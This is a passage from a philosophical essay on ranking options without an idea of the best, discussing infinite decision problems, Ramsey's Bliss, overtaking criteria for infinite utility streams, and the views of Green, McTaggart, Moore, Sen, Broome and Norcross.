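She doesn't even need to know where zero is on her scale. If she has underrated every year by 10 units, both three-year totals rise by 30 and the gain is still 2. But the zero point matters when options differ in length. Suppose she could live one more year and rates it at −3. On her scale the extra year makes her life worse, but if she has underrated every year by 10, the year is worth 7 and makes her life better.

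To find the best of several options, a person can compare the first two, keep the better one, compare it with the third, and so on. Five options take four comparisons. She doesn't have to know in advance how large the greatest total is, but the list of options has to be finite.

### A wine that improves every day

John L. Pollock imagines a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever, and asks when to drink it ("How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?", *Noûs*, 1983, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). Suppose its owner is immortal, and the wine is worth 1 unit on the first day and gains 1 unit every day after that. Opening it on day 10 gets her 10 units, but waiting until day 11 would get her 11. Whatever day she picks, the next is better. But if she waits every day, she never drinks the wine and gets nothing, which is worse than opening it on the first day.

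As with the endless extra years of life, she can compare any two options exactly, but none is best. But with the wine, accepting each improvement also leads to the worst result.

One reply is that she should settle for a day that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing". Whichever day she chooses, she will know that the next one is better. So the objection that it is irrational to choose day 1,000 when day 1,001 is better gives her no reason to prefer another day.

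It is harder to say what counts as good enough. If the wine were worth 10 − 10/n units on day n, it would be worth 9 on day 10 and 9.9 on day 100. There would still be no best day, but after day 100 she could never gain more than another 0.1 by waiting. With EverBetter Wine, she can always gain another million units by waiting another million days. She therefore can't decide when to stop from the wine's value alone and needs another standard, perhaps whether it is good enough for her daughter's wedding.

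Another reply is that she should judge whole plans instead of single steps, because the value of waiting depends entirely on what she does later. If she is going to wait forever, then by waiting on day 10 she loses 10 units instead of gaining 1. Always waiting therefore fails the test of incremental gain every day, as long as she predicts her own behaviour correctly.

But no plan for opening the bottle passes that test on every day either:

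1. Suppose her plan is to open the bottle on day 1,000. If the plan also says to open it on some later day in case she still has it, she would do better to wait on day 1,000.
2. So the plan must say that if she misses day 1,000, she will never open the bottle.
3. But if she did still have the bottle on day 1,001, she would do better to open it than to leave it for ever. So the plan fails on day 1,001.

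Judging whole plans therefore rules out waiting for ever, but it doesn't determine which day she should choose or give her a reason to keep to that choice when the day arrives. She might need to bind herself, for example by giving the bottle to a friend who will serve it on day 1,000 whatever she says. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in "Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding" (*Mind*, 2004) that when people face infinitely many decisions, the ability to make binding commitments can save perfectly rational people from guaranteed losses. This seems right about the wine, because she can easily tell which day is better but has difficulty making today's choice fit with tomorrow's.

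A small risk removes the difficulty. If there is a 1 per cent chance each night that an earthquake will break the bottle, the expected value of planning to open it on a given day rises until day 99, when it is about 37 units, stays the same for day 100, and then falls. Days 99 and 100 are therefore tied for best.

The same problem can arise without magic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) gives an example, attributed to the economist David Gale, in which an endless series of generations shares a cake that never goes stale. Suppose each generation's welfare is the square root of the fraction of the cake it eats. If four generations eat a quarter each, each gets half a unit of welfare, for a total of 2. If a hundred generations eat a hundredth each, the total is 10. Sharing the cake equally among a larger finite number of generations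 always raises the total, but if all the generations share equally, nobody gets any cake and the total is zero.

### Ramsey's Bliss

An endless future causes a different problem, because the totals may be infinite. If one policy gives a community 4 units of welfare a year for ever and another gives 3, both totals are infinite, even though the first policy is better every year. Subtracting one total from the other doesn't help, since infinity minus infinity has no definite value.

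Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, faced this problem in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) when he asked how much of its income a nation should save. He imagined a community that goes on for ever without changing in size. He assumed that enjoyments and sacrifices at different times can be added together, and he refused to count later enjoyments for less, a practice he called "ethically indefensible".

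Ramsey avoided infinite totals by measuring how far the community falls short of a highest level of welfare. As the community accumulates capital, its yearly enjoyment (the benefit of what people consume minus the burden of their work) rises, but Ramsey thought that economic causes could never raise it beyond some finite level. He called the highest obtainable level Bliss and allowed that the community might approach it without ever reaching it. The best plan is the one with the smallest total shortfall from Bliss over all time.

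For example, suppose Bliss is 10 units a year. A thrifty plan gives the community 4 units in the first year, 7 in the second and 10 every year after, so its total shortfall is 6 + 3 = 9. A more relaxed plan gives 6, 6, 7 and then 10 for ever, so its shortfall is 4 + 4 + 3 = 11. A plan that gives 8 units for ever falls short by 2 every year, so its shortfall is infinite. The thrifty plan is best, although all three give infinite welfare in total.

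If the community approaches Bliss without reaching it, it has to do so fast enough for the total shortfall to be finite. Yearly shortfalls of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, but shortfalls of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no finite sum, even though they also shrink towards zero.

Ramsey's theory therefore brings back the idea of a best state as a reference point. That state has a limited role in comparing two plans, because it cancels out just as the past did. The thrifty plan is 2 units worse than the relaxed one in the first year, 1 better in the second and 3 better in the third, so it is better by 2 overall. The difference between their shortfalls from Bliss is also 2. If Ramsey had mistakenly set Bliss at 12, both shortfalls would have been infinite, but the yearly differences would still have added up to 2.

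Bliss matters more when Ramsey works out how much to save. He illustrates this with a family whose income is £500 a year and which should, on his figures, save about £300 of it. His reasoning, which he credits partly to the economist J. M. Keynes, goes roughly as follows:

1. The family spends £200, which gives it 3 units of enjoyment a year. Bliss is 8 units, so it falls short by 5.
2. If it spent £1 more this year, it would take about 1/300 of a year longer to save £300, and would reach every later stage on the way to Bliss that much later.
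3. The delay costs it 1/300 of a year at a shortfall of 5, or 1/60 of a unit.
4. At this level of spending, an extra £1 is worth about 1/60 of a unit, so the family has no reason to spend more or less.

If Bliss were 9 units, the delay would lose the family 1/50 of a unit, and the family should save more. The answer depends on the level of Bliss because the family is moving toward it and needs to know what it is postponing. Ramsey admitted that his rule required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

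Ramsey's Bliss is a level of welfare per year rather than a greatest total, so a community could live at that level for ever while its total kept rising. In this respect it resembles the "best state of existence" that Green thought utilitarians must have in mind, although Ramsey needed a numerical value for it and Green allowed the ideal to be indeterminate. Ramsey also needed welfare per year to have a ceiling, because if each generation could be better off than the last without limit, he would have no level from which to measure the shortfall.

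### Comparing running totals

In the 1960s economists found a rule for ranking options that doesn't require a greatest total. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) credits one form of it to Atsumi (1965) and von Weizsäcker (1965), and Gale developed a similar rule in 1967. The rule keeps a running total of the differences between two options instead of adding up an endless future. In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Zame (2007) gives a version called overtaking, in which one option is better than another if, from some date onwards, the running total always favours it by at least some fixed amount.

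Ramsey's thrifty plan, for example, starts out worse than the plan that gives 8 units for ever. The yearly differences are −4, −1, then +2 every year after, so the running totals are −4, −5, −3, −1, +1, +3 and keep rising. The thrifty plan is ahead from the fifth year on, so it is better.

The rule works just as well without a highest level of welfare. Suppose one policy gives welfare of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on in successive years, and another gives 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on. The first policy's running total minus the second's is −1, −1, 0, +2, +5 and upwards, so the first policy overtakes the second in the fourth year and stays ahead.

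The lead has to be at least some fixed amount because a shrinking lead may approach zero. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, compares a stream that gives 1 unit now and nothing later with one that gives 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. The first always has the higher running total, but both add up to 1. If any lead were enough, the first would count as better only because its benefit comes sooner.

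Overtaking can't rank every pair of policies. Suppose policy A gives 2, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, … and policy B gives 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, …. The yearly differences (A minus B) are +1, −2, +2, −2, +2, …, so the running totals alternate between +1 and −1 for ever. A is ahead after every odd year and B after every even year, so neither overtakes the other. The rule doesn't make them equally good either. If they were tied, improving one of them very slightly in a single year would make it better than the other, but here it wouldn't.

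Regrouping the differences does not settle which action is better, because the answer depends on the grouping, and the generations' welfare gives no reason to prefer one grouping over the other. Grouping them as (1 − 2) + (2 − 2) + (2 − 2) and so on gives −1, which makes B better. Grouping them as 1 + (−2 + 2) + (−2 + 2) and so on gives +1, which makes A better.

We could also compare long-run averages, the kind of rule that *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* examines. Both policies average 2 units a year, so they rank equally. But a long-run average ignores any gain that lasts for a limited time. If the woman lived for ever, and her choice of job affected only the next three years, neither the gain of 2 nor a gain of 2 million would change her average.

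Overtaking does much better when two options differ only up to some date. The running total of their differences stops changing after that date, so overtaking gives the same answer as ordinary addition, with a final total of zero counting as a tie. The trouble arises only when a choice makes a difference for ever. Some choices may do so, since a couple who have a child may start a line of descendants that never ends, but people usually have little idea which option such distant differences favour.

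### Treating every generation alike

The alternating policies raise the question of whether a better rule could rank every pair. Economists usually want such a rule to meet two conditions. Under equal treatment, exchanging the welfare levels of two generations makes an endless stream neither better nor worse. Under the Pareto condition, a stream is better if some generation is better off and none is worse off. Overtaking meets both conditions but leaves some pairs unranked.

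Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, found the first obstacle. A ranking that meets both conditions and covers every pair can't be continuous, so arbitrarily small changes in each generation's welfare can sometimes overturn a clear preference. This might be tolerable, since a rule that gave absolute priority to the worst off would have the same defect.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved something stronger in "Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with Intergenerational Equity" (2003). No formula can give every stream a numerical score that respects both conditions, even if the scores are allowed to jump. The argument works even if each generation's welfare can only be 0 or 1:

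1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, and assign one to each generation.
2. For any number r between 0 and 1, let the low stream for r give 1 to each generation whose fraction is below r, and 0 to everyone else. Let the high stream for r also give 1 to one more generation. By the Pareto condition, the high stream has a higher score than the low one.
3. Now take a larger number, s. Infinitely many fractions lie between r and s, so the low stream for s benefits infinitely many generations that the low stream for r doesn't. The high stream for r benefits only one extra generation, and by equal treatment it doesn't matter which. So the low stream for s has a higher score than the high stream for r.
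4. Each number r therefore has its own gap between two scores, and none of the gaps overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as there are numbers between 0 and 1. But Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are more numbers than fractions.

A complete ranking may still be possible, because a ranking need not come from scores. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proved that no numerical score can preserve von Weizsäcker's overtaking rule either, yet people can use the rule. In 1980, Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that some complete rankings meet both conditions. His proof relies on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that lets mathematicians assume infinitely many selections have been made without saying how to make them.

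Zame showed that Svensson could not have avoided something like this, because the axioms economists ordinarily use, without the full axiom of choice, are not enough to prove that such a ranking exists. Even with the axiom of choice, nobody can define a particular ranking and prove that it meets the conditions. In a 2010 journal article, Lauwers used a different method to reach a similar result for streams of only zeros and ones. He showed that any ranking that treats generations equally and responds to improvements for infinitely many of them is either incomplete or impossible to describe explicitly. He borrows the mathematician Hermann Weyl's comparison of such existence proofs to news of a treasure that doesn't reveal where it is, and adds that in this case nobody will ever find the treasure.

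These results matter more for a criterion of conduct than Diamond's, because a ranking that nobody can describe can't help anyone choose, even if it exists.

Zame had also claimed that any ranking that treats generations equally must leave almost all pairs without a strict preference. *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (Greinecker and Nielsen, 2025) disproved this by adapting Svensson's argument to produce rankings that meet both conditions and judge one stream better than the other in almost every pair, meaning that a randomly chosen pair has zero probability of being a tie. Zame had shown that two sets of pairs each contain no measurable part with positive size, and had wrongly inferred that their union contains none either. In their correction for the journal that published Zame's paper, Greinecker and Nielsen confirm that his other theorems stand. The obstacle is therefore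 that nobody can write down a complete ranking, not that equal treatment leaves people indifferent about nearly everything.

Researchers have recently looked for weaker conditions that a score could meet. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, keep equal treatment and require one stream to count as better than another when it is worse for nobody and better for all but a finite number of generations. They prove that a score can meet both conditions exactly when the possible levels of welfare contain no series with neither a lowest nor a highest member. A score is therefore possible if the levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, since any selection from them has a lowest member. It is impossible if the levels are the fractions between 0 and 1, since these include the series …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …, which has no end in either direction.

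The score that Dubey and Laguzzi construct for the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on depends first on how many generations are at level 1, with fewer being better, then on how many are at level 2, and so on. A stream with everyone at level 2 therefore ranks above one with a single generation at level 1 and all the others at level 100. If infinitely many generations are at level 1 in both streams, they tie, so raising every second generation from level 1 to level 100 would not improve the score. This is nothing like a sum, and Sidgwick could not have accepted it as a measure of total happiness. Dubey and Laguzzi also prove that whenever such a score is impossible, so is an explicit complete ranking that meets their conditions.

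Discounting, which is also common in machine learning, avoids the problem by giving later benefits less weight. In one of Ramsey's illustrations, enjoyment now counts twice as much as the same enjoyment in a hundred years, and four times as much as in two hundred. The totals then usually become finite, but people matter less just because they live later.

Sidgwick suggested a more acceptable reason for giving less weight to the future, that people can't be sure anyone will be there. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that humanity would end, 5 units of welfare a year would have an expected total of 500, and nobody's happiness would count for less because of its date. The expected total is finite only if the risk is large enough compared with the growth in welfare. With the same risk, if welfare grew by 2 per cent a year, the total would be infinite again.

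### How much of the receding end survives

Green was right that a sum of pleasures may have no greatest value, and the wine example shows that this can matter in practice. The wine's owner can't follow the instruction to get as much pleasure as possible. Waiting doesn't bring her nearer to a maximum, just as Green's opponents couldn't get nearer to a greatest quantity of time, so she needs some other way to decide when to stop waiting.

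But an end that is never complete need not recede. On Ramsey's account, a community may never quite reach Bliss, and its total enjoyment will never be complete, but it can get closer to Bliss each year. Even where there is no Bliss to approach, as with the two policies that grow without limit, people can use the overtaking rule to tell which is better. So Green was wrong to infer that a total that is never complete can't help people choose.

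The impossibility results reveal a problem that Green did not raise. He granted that more pleasure can be compared with less, but that comparison fails for policies A and B, even if people know exactly how much pleasure each generation will have. Sidgwick's reply depends on the same comparison.

This problem also arises for people who aren't hedonists. The proofs hold whatever the numbers measure, so they would apply equally to the knowledge or courage of successive generations. If Green's perfection came in levels, and human development went on forever, he would have the same difficulty ranking two endless histories of it. He could avoid it by holding that human development ends in an eternal state, or by denying that perfection can be measured in this way.

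## Whether judging one act better requires an idea of the best

Policies that take the lead in turn for ever are unusual. In most choices people can tell which option would bring more pleasure, and Green never denied it. His doubt was whether they could approve of that option, and not merely want it, without some idea of a best state of existence. A fuller argument than he gave might go as follows:

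1. To approve of an action is to judge that it is reasonable to prefer it.
2. The fact that an action produces more of something does not by itself make it reasonable to prefer it. One soup may be saltier than another without being better.
3. So anyone who approves of an action needs a standard that shows why more would be better.
4. Such a standard has to come from an idea, however vague, of how things would be at their best.

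The first three steps are plausible, and some judgments fit the fourth as well. A doctor sees an improvement when a feverish patient's temperature falls from 40°C to 39°C, but not when a healthy person's falls from 36°C to 35°C. She approves of the first drop because she has in mind a healthy temperature of about 37°C.

Some judgments that one act is better than another don't require an idea of the best. A historian may approve of spending an afternoon in an archive because she would learn something there. She has no conception of complete historical knowledge, and she would approve just as much if someone proved that such knowledge was impossible.

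Green could reply that she has so far considered only one good, learning. Suppose her brother is ill and would like her to visit that afternoon. To approve of going to the archive all things considered, she has to think about the place of learning in a good life, alongside affection and other goods, and that looks more like having an idea of a good life as a whole. This argument is better than the one about salt, but it works only if an idea of the best life would help her choose between the archive and her brother.

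### McTaggart on the supreme good and the criterion

McTaggart had an unusually definite idea of the supreme good, which he took to be a timeless harmony of persons in which everyone's ends are completely fulfilled. But he denied that anyone could use it to decide what to do.

He begins by distinguishing what makes something good from a sign that it is good. An ordinary investor will do better by asking a good stockbroker whether a stock is safe than by trying to estimate the causes of safety himself, even though the stockbroker's confidence does not make the stock safe. In the same way, a moral criterion only has to be a reliable sign of the good that people can bring about by trying. It need not describe the supreme good or detect goods that nobody can affect.

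People need a way to decide which moral judgments to keep, because the judgments conflict and can't all be correct. Two conscientious people often disagree about what is right, and a man of forty may condemn what he approved of at twenty. So people need a criterion even if they can just see that one action is better than another, as they can feel that one plate is hotter than another. McTaggart accepted that ethics has to start from such judgments.

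No action open to anyone today would produce the supreme good, a timeless and perfect world, so people who used it to judge actions would have to ask which action brings the world nearer to it. McTaggart distinguished two ways an action might do this. It might hasten the final arrival of perfection, but that lies so far off that nobody can predict which actions would. Or its results in the near future might resemble perfection more closely. Only the second comparison seems possible for human beings, and he argued that they can seldom make even that one.

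McTaggart's main example is a proposal to let either partner end a marriage at will. A defender of marriage can point out that in a perfect world all relations between people would be constant. A reformer can answer that in a perfect world every relation would freely express the feelings of the people in it, so a marriage should end when the feelings do. McTaggart thinks both descriptions are true, because constancy and freedom never conflict in a perfect world. They do conflict in an actual marriage, and a description of a perfect world doesn't show how much of one to give up for the other.

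The same difficulty arises when goods compete only for time or money. A man with a free evening could attend a committee meeting or study metaphysics. He may be sure that both are worthwhile and that his life should include both, but he still has to decide how to spend this evening. He would enjoy the perfection of both at once in the supreme good, but he can't do that now.

Green might say that his ideal is mainly a matter of character, so a person should choose whatever a good will would choose. McTaggart thought this was no help to someone who has already decided to do what is right and wants to know what it is. Advice to take whichever course he believes best would only repeat his question. McTaggart added that the words "true" and "higher" make the ideal dangerously useful in argument, because they let people on either side appear to prove what they already believed. A reformer can call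 freedom the true order, while a defender of marriage can call order the true freedom.

McTaggart thought that uncertainty does less harm when we compare amounts of happiness than when we compare degrees of perfection. If a diner can't tell whether he would enjoy turtle or asparagus more, the difference is probably small, and he will lose little by choosing wrongly. But if he can't tell whether abolishing marriage would bring society nearer to perfection, one answer could still be much better than the other, because his uncertainty comes from not knowing enough about perfection.

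This is a strong argument against using a distant ideal as a guide, though the diner's task is easier than predicting how a change in marriage law would affect a whole country's happiness. The argument does not settle what "better" means. McTaggart still held that when two goods conflict, one of them would bring people nearer to the supreme good, and that they ought to choose it. So he agreed with Green that better means nearer to the best, and denied only that people can use the best to find out which of two actions is better.

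### Four cases, one without a solution

Happiness is an incomplete guide for McTaggart, because his supreme good requires both that people's ideals be fully developed and that the world satisfy them. Happiness measures roughly how well the world satisfies the ideals people already have, but not how good those ideals are. A man who learns to love the truth may have to exchange a comforting belief for a depressing one, and someone who becomes more sympathetic may suffer more from other people's misery.

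He therefore distinguished four cases, according to what the happier course does to people's ideals:

1. It also develops them. A woman would enjoy singing in a choir, and it would improve her musical taste. She should join, since she gains in both respects.
2. It makes no visible difference to them. She can take her holiday in either of two weeks and would enjoy the first more. She should choose the first week.
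3. It will change them, but nobody can tell whether for better or worse. She would be happier in another city, where she would make new friends and take up new interests. She should move, because the gain in happiness is at least known.
4. It seems to make them worse. A drug would relieve her pain but leave her mind permanently less clear. McTaggart could find no reasonable solution.

McTaggart rejected the way most people would try to solve the fourth case, which is to compare the amounts of happiness and development at stake. He reported that they would approve of taking the drug to escape agony at the cost of a slightly duller mind, but not to escape a mild headache. He thought this assumed that people know, at least roughly, how much happiness is worth how much development, and he saw no way they could know it. Only the supreme good could provide a common standard, and nobody knows exactly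 how near to it either a clear mind or a painless life would bring anyone.

McTaggart did not think this mattered much in practice. Actions also affect other people, and the happiness a man gives them usually goes together with the development of his ideals. People often can't prevent their ideals from developing anyway. No teacher could make most boys keep their childish preference for sweets over claret, so nobody has to decide whether that would be better. And since he believed that the supreme good is the true nature of reality, he was confident that it would come about whatever people chose. Readers who don't share that belief will find the fourth case more worrying than he did.

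### Moore's objections

In *Mr. McTaggart's Ethics*, Moore (1903) first objected to making the supreme good the only good. If nothing else has value, one action can be better than another only by helping to bring about the supreme good, and McTaggart himself held that nobody can tell which actions do that. If an action can instead be better because its results resemble the supreme good, those results have value in themselves, and the supreme good is not the only good.

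This objection also applies to defining "better" as "nearer to the best". Being nearer to a destination is worth nothing to a traveller who will never arrive, unless the places on the way are worth visiting in themselves. If they are, it should be possible to compare them by what makes them worth visiting.

Moore thought people make such comparisons easily. He compared someone who feels great pleasure in loving another person with a drunkard who gets twice as much pleasure from breaking crockery. He had no doubt that the first state of mind was far more than twice as good as the second. He was equally sure that a lifetime of genuineness was worth more than a moment's enjoyment of turtle soup. If people can make these judgments, the fourth case can sometimes be solved, and common sense was right to look at the amounts.

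Moore also argued that McTaggart relied on similar judgments. McTaggart had said that public schools cure boys of pretence but make them somewhat philistine, or indifferent to art and ideas, and that nobody could tell whether the exchange brings them nearer to heaven. Moore replied that this question is hard only because everyone can see that culture is better than philistinism and genuineness is better than pretence, but each kind of schooling offers one of these goods and sacrifices the other.

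The third case provoked his most ingenious objection. McTaggart advises people to choose the happier course when they can't tell which course is better in other respects. Suppose that a father can't tell whether a public school or an education at home would be better for his son on the whole:

1. The public school is clearly better for genuineness, and the father can't tell which option is better in all other respects taken together. So, by the same principle, he should choose the public school.
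2. Education at home is clearly better for culture, and he can't tell which option is better in all other respects taken together. So he should choose education at home.
3. The principle therefore supports both choices, and it can't be a reason for either.

Moore went too far in concluding that an advantage in pleasure is no better as a tie-breaker than an advantage in anything else. A known advantage does count if the father thinks the other respects are as likely to favour one option as the other, and by similar amounts. Suppose the happier course is better by 1 unit of happiness, and the difference in everything else could be anything from 10 units in its favour to 10 units against, with every amount equally likely. The happier course is then better on the whole unless that difference goes against it by more than 1 unit, so it has a 55 per cent chance of being better.

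The father cannot consistently think this about both comparisons, because the public school would be better if everything except genuineness were evenly balanced, and home would be better if everything except culture were. The objection therefore shows that being unable to tell which option is better is different from having reason to think them evenly balanced. McTaggart's advice is sound only in the second situation, and he gave no reason to think that people are usually in it.

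Moore doubted that pleasure was a good criterion even there, because he thought it a very slight good. Suppose that a choice involves pleasure worth 1 unit and knowledge worth 10. Someone who always follows pleasure may lose 10 units to gain 1, while someone who always follows knowledge can lose no more than 1. The case for following knowledge depends on those relative values, which Moore thought self-evident. Sidgwick, who also relied on careful reflection, had concluded that knowledge matters only because it contributes to happiness.

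Both men could make these judgments without describing a best state. In *Principia Ethica*, published the same year, Moore explained why he thought such judgments come first. He wrote that "ideal" can mean the best state conceivable, the best state possible in this world, or simply something good in itself to a high degree. People must know which things are ideal in the last sense, he said, before they can work out what is ideal in the other two. If he was right, the historian's idea of a good life comes from what she already thinks about learning and affection, so consulting it can't tell her how to weigh them.

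### Perfection as a direction

In *Hedonism Among Idealists (I.)*, Bosanquet (1903) questioned McTaggart's sums and defended perfection as a guide to conduct. His later book *The Principle of Individuality and Value* (1912) helps explain this defence. There he makes completeness and freedom from contradiction the test of both value and truth. On that view, people use perfection by looking for conflicts in the life they already have and finding an arrangement that removes them without leaving out anything important, rather than by picturing a perfect world and copying it.

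Suppose the man choosing between the committee meeting and the metaphysics book is the committee's treasurer and has promised to present the accounts that evening. If he stays at home, he defeats a purpose of his own and lets down the people who rely on him, while the book can wait until tomorrow. He can see that going to the meeting makes his life more coherent, although he has no idea what a perfectly coherent life would be.

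This is a good answer to McTaggart's complaint that heaven contains no committees. But a life can be free from conflict because it has little in it. A hermit with one purpose may have a more coherent life than a doctor with three children, but few people would conclude that his is better. Bosanquet also required completeness, so he would have to say how much conflict a fuller life is worth. That question resembles McTaggart's about freedom and constancy in marriage.

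The test is most useful when one option is both fuller and more coherent than another. In those cases we can use the idea of perfection to rank the options without knowing what the best would be, and Green's phrase "however indeterminate" might describe this kind of idea. If so, the claim that approval requires an ideal is much easier to accept, but it no longer counts against Sidgwick, because "more happiness" can be used to rank options in the same way.

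### Two societies and a perfect one

Political philosophers have had a similar dispute about justice. John Rawls began *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by looking for the principles of a perfectly just society, which he thought would provide the basis for dealing with injustice in actual societies. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected in "What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?" (2006), and later in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), that a description of a perfectly just society is neither sufficient nor necessary for comparing two imperfect ones.

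Sen argued that an idea of the best isn't sufficient for ranking societies because they can fall short of perfection in different ways. Suppose a perfectly just society has a free press and no child poverty. One country has a free press but 30 per cent child poverty, while another censors its newspapers but has only 5 per cent child poverty. The ideal does not determine which country is nearer to it, just as McTaggart's ideal did not determine whether to prefer freedom or constancy.

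Even if people could measure how closely two societies resemble the ideal, the closer one might be worse. Sen gives the example of someone who likes red wine best. A mixture of red and white is closer to red wine than white wine is, but this person may well prefer white wine to the mixture.

The argument that an ideal isn't necessary is that we can compare two options without one. Nobody needs to know that Everest is the highest mountain to compare the heights of two others. Similarly, people who disagree about what a perfectly just society would be like, or who have never thought about it, can agree that abolishing slavery makes a society more just.

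Green could object that mountains are easy to compare because everyone knows what height is, whereas people have to work out what justice is. That is true, but they can work it out without describing perfect justice. Opponents of slavery can say what is wrong with owning people, selling their children and punishing them for running away. These reasons show why a society without slavery would be better, whatever the rest of that society was like.

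### Improvements that lead away from the best

A. John Simmons defended Rawls in "Ideal and Nonideal Theory" (2010). He argued that comparing two societies is not enough, because people also need to know where each could lead. A reform that makes a society more just now may make perfect justice harder to reach later.

Suppose five possible societies lie in a row, each one reform away from its neighbours, with values of 3, 5, 4, 2 and 9. People who start in the first society and accept only reforms that improve matters will move from 3 to 5 and then stop, because the next reform would take them down to 4. To reach the society worth 9, they would have to accept two successive reforms that made things worse.

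Simmons is right that a rule of always taking the next improvement can leave people stuck. But they can escape by comparing options over a longer period. Suppose each reform takes a decade, and we score how well people live in each decade. A society that stays where it is scores 5, 5, 5, 5, and one that carries out the reforms scores 4, 2, 9, 9, and so on. The reformed society's total is behind by 1 after the first decade and by 4 after the second. It draws level after the third and is ahead from the fourth.

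To see this, people have to know about the society worth 9, but not that it is the best. Another society worth 12 further along the row would not change the comparison between staying and reforming. So the example shows that people need to look beyond the nearest options, which is a weaker demand than having an idea of the best. It also leaves open whether the reform is fair, because people living in the first two decades bear the losses and later generations get most of the gains.

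Gerald Gaus used landscapes of this kind in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He pointed out that Sen would be right if values rose steadily towards the best society, because people could reach it one improvement at a time. An ideal is useful as a guide only if the landscape has several peaks, since people may then have to choose between a nearby improvement and a step towards the ideal that makes things worse for now.

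But Gaus did not conclude that they should pursue the ideal. People know much more about societies similar to their own than about very different ones, so they can be fairly confident about the 5 and the 4 but have to guess at the 9. The people who most need an ideal to guide them are therefore also likely to know least about it. Suppose the distant society might be worth only 1, and there is no way back. Over five decades, staying put gives 25 units. Reform gives 4 + 2 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 33 if the guess is right and 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9 if it is wrong. Reform is worth the risk only if the chance of being right is above two-thirds.

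### The theory of second best

In the row of five societies, the one worth 2 is the worst of all, even though it is only one reform away from the best. Economists had known since the 1950s that this can easily happen. In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), R. G. Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for maximum efficiency, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable. An economy that meets more of the conditions may be worse than one that meets fewer.

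A common illustration is a factory that has no competitors and pollutes a river. An ideal economy would have neither fault. Suppose six customers would pay £10, £9, £8, £7, £6 and £5 for one unit each of the factory's product. Each unit costs £5 to make and does £4 of damage to people downstream, which the factory doesn't pay for.

- As a monopolist charging everyone the same price, the factory makes the most profit at £8. It sells three units, worth £27 to the customers. They cost £15 to make and do £12 of damage, so the net benefit to everyone is zero.
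- If competitors force the price down to £5, all six customers buy. Their units are worth £45 to them, but cost £30 to make and do £24 of damage. The net result is a loss of £9.
- If there is competition and producers also have to pay for the damage, the price is £9 and two customers buy. The units are worth £19 and cost £18 in all, which leaves a net benefit of £1, the highest possible.

Introducing competition alone removes one of the two faults and makes matters worse by £9, because the high price had been limiting the pollution.

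Acting more as people would in a perfect society can also make things worse. Everyone in that society would answer officials honestly, but if officials are hunting for refugees, a family hiding one would make things worse by answering honestly.

The theory doesn't imply that partial improvements usually fail. If the factory hadn't polluted, competition would have been a gain. Partial improvements can fail when the value of meeting one condition depends on whether others are met. The same kind of dependence prevents people from adding up the years of a life one at a time. An ideal is most likely to have interdependent parts if it is the sort of harmonious whole that idealists described. McTaggart himself said that any element of the supreme good is perfect only if all the rest are. Resemblance to such a whole is therefore a poor measure of how good something is.

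Monopoly and competition could also be compared without knowing the ideal, by adding up what the customers gained and what the units cost. The result would have been the same if nobody had worked out that £1 was the most anyone could achieve.

### Broome's reduction of goodness to betterness

John Broome reversed Green's order of explanation. In "Goodness Is Reducible to Betterness" (1993), he argued that once people know which things are better than which, and by how much, there is nothing more to know about how good those things are.

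Broome applied this to the old question of whether death is bad for the person who dies. Suppose a woman dies at 80. If she had lived to 90, she would have had ten more years worth 3 units each, so dying at 80 is 30 units worse for her than dying at 90, but better than dying at 60. Broome thinks the question of whether her death at 80 was really bad has no further answer, and only seems to have one because the word "bad" leaves unstated the comparison the speaker has in mind.

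Even the zero on a scale can be defined by comparison. Saying that a year of life is worth more than zero to someone means that living through it is better for her than dying at its start.

If "best" is defined in terms of "better", it means only that nothing is better. This explains why someone who owns a wine that improves for ever can rank every day on which she might open it, although no day is the best. Her comparisons are plainly meaningful, but they wouldn't be if "better" meant "nearer to the best", because there is no best day.

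Some judgments of value don't look comparative. A man with a toothache seems to know that the pain is bad without comparing it with anything. Broome can reply that the man knows it would be better not to have the pain, and this seems to be at least a large part of what the man knows.

Green could accept the reduction and still ask how people find out which things are better. Broome's argument is about what there is to know, and it could be correct even if people always judged what is better by consulting an ideal. The historian and the opponents of slavery are better evidence that they don't always do so. But the reduction does show that "better" makes sense without a best, which Green had doubted.

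### Better and worse without right and wrong

Utilitarians usually say that an action is right if no available alternative would produce more good, and wrong otherwise. In "The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism" (2006) and *Morality by Degrees* (2020), Alastair Norcross argued that they should drop this claim. On his view, the fundamental moral facts about an action are how much better or worse it is than the alternatives, and no further fact makes it right or wrong.

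One of his reasons is that any line between right and wrong seems arbitrary. Suppose a woman could give any part of her income to charity, and each extra 1 per cent would do the same amount of good. If morality requires her to give 10 per cent, giving 9 per cent is wrong and giving 10 per cent is right. But the step from 9 to 10 does as much good as the step from 10 to 11, so it is hard to see why the first step should matter more. Utilitarians can avoid an arbitrary percentage by requiring her to do as much good as she can. Then nearly everything anyone does is wrong, and someone who gives away half her income fails in her duty, as does someone who gives nothing.

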